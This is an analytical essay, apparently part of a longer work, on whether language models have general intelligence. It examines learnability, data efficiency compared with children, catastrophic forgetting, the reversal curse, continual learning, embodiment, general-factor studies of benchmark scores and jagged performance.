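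Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. A problem can be intractable in general even though the cases people care about are easy. Fortnow makes the same point in a later post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, where he says he firmly believes that P ≠ NP but notes that neural networks could still work perfectly well on the problems that matter to us. Language models already predict the next word of human text far better than chance, so learning at least this part of human behaviour is not intractable in the way the theorem describes. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is only a small part of human behaviour, and that a few years of success on limited tests don't show that the rest is learnable. That may be true, but whether the rest is learnable would then be an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

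The theorem is also about imitating people, which general intelligence doesn't require. Evolution produced human intelligence without copying an existing one.

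## Does it matter that models need so much data and then stop learning?

A child learns to talk from a few years of conversation and keeps learning for life. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and its weights stay fixed afterwards. It also has no physical experience of the world. Critics see each difference as a sign that something is missing from the model's intelligence, even if it does well on tests.

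### A child's share of words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech not addressed to them. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training a model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. These figures are 125,000 and 330,000 times the child's 100 million. Many tokens are only pieces of words, so the ratios in words are somewhat lower, and 100,000 is a reasonable round figure.

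The model also learns far more than the child, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law and chemistry, so it is fairer to ask what a network can learn from as many words as a child encounters. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that Warstadt and colleagues organised, entrants trained networks on 10 or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. They could reuse the text as often as they liked. On the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning networks beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. Arranging the material from easy to hard mostly didn't help.

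Transformers can therefore learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. They have more trouble learning what the words mean. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of home videos, which record what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more text, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on artificial text. A two-year-old who hears the word "hot" has usually also touched something hot, but the transcript doesn't record that experience.

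### Do evolution and the senses supply the missing data?

One reply is that children aren't really learning from so little, because evolution has prepared their brains. Evolution probably did supply a good way of learning and some useful assumptions, for example that objects persist when out of sight, but it can't have supplied anything like a model's training text. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it holds about 750 megabytes. At four bytes a token, Motif 3's training text is about 50 terabytes, over 60,000 times as much.

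People learn from far fewer words than models have needed so far, and evolution can explain this difference but doesn't remove it. The human way of learning took hundreds of millions of years of animal life to evolve. Anyone who counts that history as training data should also count the decades of experiments that led engineers to the transformer.

Another reply is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. How much this adds depends on whether you count tokens or bytes. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel puts an hour of video at around a million tokens. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 57,000 waking hours by the age of 13, which would make about 57 billion tokens. Motif 3's training text is still about 220 times larger. Yann LeCun, counting bytes, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has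 taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest models had received from text.

Most of those bytes are repetitive, since a kitchen wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well without them. The senses probably explain part of the gap in world knowledge that *Baby Scale* found, but the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent.

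### Slow in training, quick in a session

AI companies have a different reply, which Patel describes before criticising it. He grants that models are a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples during training. But the companies argue that they train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions, so what matters is how quickly it learns within a session. Models can learn very quickly there. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people needed.

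The difference in speed comes partly from how much the model stores. Patel compares the two ways of storing information in Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens gives the average room in the weights for each token of training text:

(70 billion × 16) / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits

When the same model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of vectors per token for attention to use later. That is about 35 million times as much storage as its weights provide per token of training text. The model can use a fact in the prompt immediately and in detail, but it retains little of a fact in the training text unless other texts repeat it. However, a prompt of a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes of memory.

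A learner's efficiency also depends on whether we count simulated practice as experience. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after both had played for two hours. But for every step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games. A person who rehearses a speech alone does something similar on a smaller scale.

Slow learning in training can leave gaps in what a model can do, so it matters even under a definition like Chen and colleagues', which disregards how long the learning took. A company can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming task and reinforce whatever works, but it can't rerun an election or the founding of a business a thousand times, and the outcome may take years. Patel concludes that a system must learn from few examples to get good at such things. The companies are betting that a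 model with enough practice in programming and mathematics will learn the rest within a session, which Patel considers an open question.

### Why new learning overwrites old

Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew before as it learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when they taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. The network forgot the first set of sums as it learned the second.

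A network with only two weights can show why this happens. Suppose that it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

With both weights at 1, the model has learnt to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second weight has no effect here because its input is 0, so training only changes the first weight, raising it to 3. The new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would produce both correct answers, and training would find them if it kept including the old example.

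Large models have room for many more facts, but each weight still contributes to many abilities. Mixing in old data works for large models too, which is one reason companies usually improve a model in large, expensive training runs. Smaller updates do less damage, but the model also learns less from them. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) observe that attempts at continual learning have degraded what language models first learned, while people consolidate new memories during sleep with little harm to old ones.

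Because of this, a model can use a fact throughout one session and not have access to it in the next. If a user mentions that the office has moved to Leeds, the model will then give the old address in the next session unless some software has saved the new one.

### The reversal curse

Even a fact that does reach the weights may be hard to use. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could give the name from the description 97% of the time, but almost never the description from the name. It also failed to reverse facts taught with the name first. The same seemed to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent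 in only 33%.

GPT-4 easily reversed a statement that was in its prompt, so it could do the logic. The likely cause of the failure is that pretraining only teaches a model to predict what comes next. Training on a sentence that ends in "Uriah Hawthorne" makes the name more probable after the title, without making the title more probable after the name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments, in which the gap nearly vanished once the training data contained both orders.

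The reversal curse has since become much weaker in practice. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing word. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of ordinary questions about its stored facts and 74% of reversed ones. A chain of thought reduced the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce unaided, as people can when a name is on the tip of their tongue.

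Facts on Wikipedia often appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order, so these results don't show that a model trained on one order now learns the other. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised the success rate of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50% without showing it the reversed facts. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still calls the curse a fundamental failure. That seems too strong, because a little extra thinking mostly removes the problem, but the curse does show that models use information in the prompt much more flexibly than information in their weights.

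### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that continual learning was the main thing missing from language models. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also had faults at first, but they noticed what worked and improved. A model would start making good suggestions about four paragraphs into an essay, after he had rewritten its earlier attempts, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended.

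He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has also never played. No notes would be good enough to teach someone that way. The analogy is a little unfair, because a language model is rarely a complete beginner. It is more like an experienced musician who joins a new band every morning and reads a page about what the band likes. Notes would help that musician a lot, though probably less than six months of rehearsals would.

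Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. Hassabis also counts continual learning among the abilities still missing. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Patel's essay, thought the difference was one of degree. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning does much the same. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking, and other problems, such as getting confused, usually limit models more in programming.

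Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel's September 2025 interview with him, Sutton says that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. When someone acts in the world, the result shows whether their expectation was right. A model that answers a question gets no such check, and it doesn't change if the user's reaction is unexpected. Sutton concludes that the model has no goal and no standard of truth, and so has nothing to learn from continually.

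This describes pretraining well but fits reinforcement learning badly, because there a program's tests or a proof checker provide the kind of result Sutton asks for. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but replies that mathematics is calculation, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience. Patel also pointed out that models change course within a session when an approach fails. The games in ARC-AGI-3 later gave a clearer example, since a player can only win by revising its theory after unexpected results.

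Sutton's objection is stronger over longer periods. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that the world is so much more complicated than any mind that every system must rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in, because no amount of prior training could cover everything. He is founding a company to build systems that learn this way and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The method he cites is best known for keeping a network able to learn new tasks, as he, Shibhansh Dohare and others showed in 2024. That is a different ability from remembering old tasks.

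### Notes, long contexts and updated weights

Companies have tried to get the effects of continual learning without changing the weights. The simplest way is to give the model a longer prompt. Both DeepSeek-V4 models accept a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at that length, the larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for past tokens.

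A million tokens of text is roughly 750,000 words, enough for the documents and messages of many projects. At a million tokens an hour, a video of someone working 40-hour weeks for six months, or about 1,040 hours, would take about a billion tokens, a thousand times too many for a million-token prompt. Patel doubts that longer prompts will close this gap. People compress their working lives into habits and a sense of what matters rather than keeping a complete record, and he thinks this compression helps them apply old lessons to new cases.

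Notes compress too, and models have become better at writing them. In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, where a model keeps only what it writes down, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 18.5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. With its full reasoning preserved, it did slightly worse than Astra, so its lead probably came from better notes rather than greater skill at the games. But a summary can leave out something important. Patel has seen Claude Code, a programming agent, undo an improvement that had taken them a long time to find, because its summary omitted the reason for it.

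With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the prompt. The store can be any size, and this solves the case of the office in Leeds. Retrieval works less well for an editor's feel for what an audience enjoys, because no single document contains it. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long prompts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together let a model function as if it were learning on the job, but presents this as an untested sketch.

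Updating the weights during use has had more modest results. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a small open model on single passages, then asked it questions about them without showing the text. Training on the passage alone hardly helped, and the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. When it had learned to write out the passage's implications first and train on those as well, it answered 47% correctly. After a series of these updates, it began to forget the earlier passages.

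The largest working example that Patel describes is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It receives over 400 million requests a day, and all of them train it in the same skill. Patel knew of no product that learned different things for different users; one person's sessions contain too little data. A promising method is self-distillation, in which developers train the original model to match the predictions it would make with the transcript of a long session in its prompt, so that it can keep the lessons without the transcript. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that models would learn any office job as well as a person by 2032. In his later essay, he describes how a model might, by the end of 2027, work alongside someone for a week and then absorb what it had learned.

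### What people with amnesia show

Some critics treat the ability to form new long-term memories as a requirement for general intelligence, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of ten equal parts of their definition of AGI. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) criticises language models by comparing them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories after an injury and relies on tattoos and photographs. But he is plainly intelligent, since he spends the film investigating a murder.

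Henry Molaison is the best-known real case of a person who could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He lost this ability in 1953, when a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly more than before the operation. He could hold a conversation and do crosswords, though he soon forgot having done so. If Molaison had general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require the ability to form such memories.

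Molaison had learned normally for 27 years before the operation, and a language model also learned a great deal before its weights were fixed. A critic can still object to the comparison because Molaison hadn't lost all long-term learning. Over three days he became good at tracing a star while looking at it in a mirror, although he never remembered having practised. A model with fixed weights can't improve even in this way. On the other hand, it can keep a million tokens in its context, while Molaison lost track of things within minutes.

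His case is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a system has no general intelligence if it can't form new long-term memories. The deficit still matters, since Molaison needed care for the rest of his life and could not have learned a new profession. It is irrelevant if general intelligence only means reasoning well about the problem at hand, but it counts under ARC Prize's definition, which requires the ability to acquire any skill a person can. By that standard, current models fall short on skills that take months to learn and won't fit into notes.

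### Does intelligence need a body?

Fellous and colleagues suspect that general intelligence requires a body. Every agent that everyone agrees is intelligent has one, and the clever behaviour of chimpanzees and dolphins is continuous with that of people. They suggest that acting in the world and feeling the consequences gives an agent an understanding it can use flexibly, and that giving language models a body may turn their simulated general intelligence into real general intelligence. Sutton similarly told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

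A related worry is that a model can't learn what words mean from text alone. It seems to be in the position of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who would only get from one unknown word to another. But the pattern of connections between words contains a surprising amount of information. People blind from birth can learn from conversation that purple is more like blue than like yellow. They have a body and other senses, but none of these gives them any experience of colour.

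The fact that all known intelligent agents have bodies is weak evidence that intelligence requires one, since they also have livers and nobody concludes that intelligence requires a liver. A common reply to the claim that intelligence requires a body is to imagine a disembodied alien that contacts us by radio, learns our languages and helps us with our physics. Hardly anyone would call it unintelligent after learning that it had no body. This shows that a body isn't part of what we mean by intelligence, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop without one, because we simply imagined that it did.

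The example of the paralysed physicist Stephen Hawking has a similar weakness, since he grew up with a healthy body. Children with spinal muscular atrophy are a better example, because many never walk, and they generally score in the normal range on intelligence tests. So a child doesn't need to explore the world on foot to become intelligent. But these children still see, hear and feel, and they can act through other people by asking for things, so they don't show that a mind could do without perception or action altogether.

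Language models are also no longer as cut off from the world as the argument assumes. Developers train many of them on images, and some on sound and video. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it senses its surroundings and acts on them, though they also expect it to have a lasting identity and a body with physical limits. An agent that explores an unfamiliar game or operates a computer meets part of this definition.

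If bodily experience were the missing ingredient, training on robot data should also make a model better at other things. The best-documented early experiments mostly found that web data helped robots, but that robot data had no obvious benefit for language. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2, which combined robot data with images and text from the web, succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for a predecessor that had learned mainly from robots. The same year, Danny Driess and colleagues at Google trained language models on images and robot tasks. The smallest model lost 87% of its ability to generate language, another case of forgetting, while the largest lost about 4%. These experiments used little robot data by the standards of pretraining, so a larger amount might have a different effect.

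LeCun's version of the argument is about what models can do. Kahn reports that he said at Davos that language is easy compared with the physical world, which is why we have systems that pass the bar exam but no household robots. A teenager can learn to load any dishwasher in minutes, and if general intelligence includes tasks of that kind, a model that can't do them lacks part of general intelligence. But LeCun's prediction that training on text could never lead to human-level intelligence looks much less secure in mathematics, where systems with no physical experience have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

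## Do scores on many tests point to one general ability?

Language models that do better than others on law tests usually do better on chemistry tests too. Psychologists began to speak of general intelligence because people show the same pattern. Critics point out that a single model can solve very hard problems and fail at easy ones. Both findings can be true, because the first is about differences between models and the second is about differences between tasks.

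### How a general factor works

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated. People's scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Factor analysis accounts for these correlations by supposing that every test measures a shared factor, g, plus something of its own:

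score = λ · g + remainder

The number λ is the test's loading, which shows how strongly the test depends on g. If the scores are in standard units and the remainders of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on g, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and arithmetic and memory at 0.42. Researchers observe only the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is the loading, 0.8. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g explains. In this example the average share is about 50%, at the top of the 40% to 50% range usually found in people.

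A general factor doesn't prove that there is a general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. If each test draws on a random 500 of 1,000 small, unrelated skills, any two tests share about 250 skills and correlate at about 0.5, though none of the skills is general. A general factor could also arise because abilities help one another develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which few psychologists dispute, from g as a single cause inside the head, which many dispute.

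### The general factor in language models

In the first analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse, which is hard to explain with a single ability. But the statistical model fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models. The three factors also correlated with one another, so a more general factor could underlie them.

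Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The 12 tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, history and medicine. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, but found only one, for knowledge and reading.

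Studies from 2026 found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that all ten benchmarks in its analysis had loadings above 0.76. It treats this as a flaw in the benchmarks, since many of them measure much the same thing. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the largest sample, and its tasks included detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

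| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the factors share |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods, but most are well above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac suggest two ordinary reasons. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so luck affected the scores less. The tests were also all verbal, while batteries for people include spatial puzzles. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people.

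### Size, date and training data

Among children aged 3 to 18, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Model size could similarly explain why language models' scores on different tests correlate. The models in these samples range from very small to very large, and the larger ones have usually also learned from more text. A larger model could be better at law and at chemistry for separate reasons that both come with greater size and more training text.

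Kearns tested this by estimating how well a model of a given size typically does on each task, then comparing how far each model was above or below that level. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size is stronger than these figures support. A correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people, and size accounted for less than half of the variation in the main factor.

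Kearns also reports an analysis that included model size, in which the dominant factor split into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. That analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling, rather than size, seems to have split the factor.

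Release dates have a similar effect, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share of variance that the first factor explained fell from 90% to 77%. Neither correction accounts for everything that models have in common, such as overlapping training data. But correcting for size may remove too much. More muscle helps a weightlifter lift almost anything because it increases their general strength. If size similarly increases some shared ability in larger networks, it is a cause of the general factor rather than a rival explanation of it.

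Even with perfect corrections, the correlations would describe only differences between models, so they couldn't show how any one model works. Expensive phones tend to have better cameras, sharper screens and longer-lasting batteries than cheap ones, but no single component does all three jobs. And if every model had the same general ability, factor analysis would not detect it, because it would cause no differences in scores. The same limitations apply to studies of people, which is one reason psychologists still argue about what g is.

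The general factor justifies predicting that a model which beats its rivals on several tests will probably beat them on the next one. It is also weak evidence against the idea that developers prepare their models for each test separately. Scores from such preparation would correlate across tests only if the same companies prepared for all of them, though the richest companies might well do so.

Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as developers specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among models from the year to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months, but each group contained only seven models. Krakauer also reports that, with the general factor removed, models that are strong on some tests tend to be weak on others. This would suggest a trade-off, but removing the factor nearly guarantees it. The five tests had almost equal loadings on the factor, so each model's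 five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one test forces lower scores on others. With no real trade-off, the average correlation between five tests would be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

### Ten human abilities

Psychologists have also used factor analysis to sort human abilities into broad groups. The best-known result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing below g. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten abilities from this theory and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across them. Each ability counts for up to 10 percentage points towards an AI's overall score. The team included the critic Gary Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

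| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on the long-term storage tasks, which include recalling the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and document searches as ways to cover up this weakness. In October 2025, they thought no system was likely to reach 100% within a year.

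Anyone can set the framework's tasks, so it can be applied to newer models. The three reasoning points GPT-5 lost were for discovering rules from examples and from feedback. GPT-6 Astra would probably recover most of them, judging by how it learned the games in ARC-AGI-3. Its memory score would depend on whether notes saved by the surrounding software count. If they don't, a model with fixed weights would reach only 90% even with full marks for everything else. A person with amnesia as severe as Henry Molaison's would face the same limit, which suggests that 100% is too strict a requirement for having general intelligence at all.

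Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, but the choice has a modest effect on the score. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed, which matter little to a system that works in text, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%. Doubling the weight of long-term storage would lower it to 51%.

Averaging itself makes a bigger difference, because it lets a strength make up for a complete failure elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation for n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ:

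M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise imbalance more. For scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 when p is 1, 30 as p approaches 0 and 18 when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

GPT-5's low result comes largely from its zero for memory storage. The formula can't be calculated with a zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. At p = 0, counting memory storage as 1% instead of practically nothing would raise GPT-5 from 16% to about 39%. Fourati justifies the penalty by arguing that the weakest part of a system limits the whole. Poor long-term storage does limit some work, such as learning a job over several months, but evidently not all work, since the models behind the autumn's mathematical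 proofs presumably had fixed weights too.

A test can also measure one thing in people and another in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standard procedure makes a human test repeatable but doesn't make it valid for AI. Vocabulary tests are a good guide to human intelligence partly because people have to work out the meanings of most words from a few encounters. A model trained on millions of uses of each word can get the same score without being good at learning words from a few examples. Repeating a list of digits strains human memory, but a transformer can look back at the list in its input.

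### Hard problems solved, easy ones failed

The unevenness in these scores is popularly called jagged intelligence. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that surpasses people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at primary-school problems. She argues that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. She quotes Ilya Sutskever's view that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If the successes came from a general ability, one would expect models to handle the easier tasks as well.

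Mitchell's claim seems to contradict the factor studies, in which success on one test predicted success on others even better than it does in people. Three invented models and an invented person show how both can be true:

| | Olympiad problems solved | Everyday plans without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |
| Model C | 50% | 20% |
| Typical person | 1% | 85% |

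The correlation across the three models is perfect, because the model that is best at olympiad problems is also best at planning. But each model is much better at the task people find harder. A strong general factor therefore doesn't refute the argument from jaggedness.

Mitchell's main example, a problem about kiwis with an irrelevant remark about their size, is out of date because such remarks now hardly affect the better models. But newer examples are easy to find. GPT-5.6 solved nearly all of a set of hard science problems but often failed when a later statement contradicted an earlier step. Claude Opus 4.8 did the engineering for two research projects but exceeded the page limit. Inkling 2 Small solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored close to zero on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

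One reply is that "easy" here means easy for people. Recognising a face feels effortless because we evolved specialised machinery for it, while multiplying two six-digit numbers feels hard, though it requires far less computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult-level tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People could likewise struggle with tasks that are easy for another species. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee remembered the positions of briefly shown numerals better than university students did, though later experiments found that people could catch up with practice.

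Human abilities are uneven too. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.5, someone in the top 2% on one will on average be only around the top 16% on the other. Some people are far more uneven. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote celebrated books but had great trouble recognising faces, sometimes including his own.

These replies work well against comparisons between different kinds of task, such as olympiad problems and planning. They are less convincing when a model fails at a slightly different version of a problem it has just solved, because both versions require the same abilities. Sacks's difficulty was at least consistent. Jaggedness is better evidence against general ability when it appears within one kind of task. That jaggedness has shrunk for changes of wording but remains large for false premises and contradictions. Striking examples also exaggerate the problem somewhat,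 because even rare mistakes happen often when so many people use these models, and people share the absurd ones.

### Measuring generality and dropping intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose to stop asking whether models are intelligent. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI and keep only generality, the aim that a system should do well at many tasks. They drop stability, the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism, the assumption that a hidden property called intelligence produces the results.

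Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three games. The second assumes that training on handball and badminton is enough, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single setting suits all three games. The example shows that one can pursue generality without assuming that a few tasks are enough or that one ability underlies them all. It doesn't refute realism about such an ability, because Dhar and colleagues simply stipulate that the games make incompatible demands. They also argue that results on tests like ARC are a poor guide to users' preferences and to performance on practical tasks. That may be true of ARC, but in the factor studies scores on most tests were closely correlated.

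Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance over all relevant tasks. They then point out that averages can mislead, because two models with the same average may fail in different places. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and calculate how widely a model's successes are spread, using a formula from José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is high when a model succeeds up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. Here is the calculation for three invented models and ten levels of difficulty:

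| Model | Average success | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves levels 1–5, never 6–10 | 50% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Solves every level half the time | 50% | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Always solves every level | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

The measure separates the first two models, which have the same average, and correctly shows that the second is less predictable. But it ranks the perfect model last. A model that could solve only the easiest level would have zero spread and therefore infinite generality. The number is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

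The calculation also requires a scale of difficulty, so it depends on the disputed meaning of "easy". Dhar and colleagues base difficulty on the resources a task requires, but people and transformers need different resources for the same task. A model that proves theorems but makes mistakes when planning a wedding has low generality on a human scale, because it succeeds at hard tasks and fails at easier ones. The same results might follow the order of difficulty if the scale were based on the resources the model needs.

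Their proposal would still improve the debate in one respect, because researchers can test how widely a model succeeds without agreeing on what intelligence is. It would leave out little of a definition like Chen and colleagues', which is already about breadth and depth. But it would leave out how much practice a model needed, which Chollet cares about most, because average success doesn't measure that.
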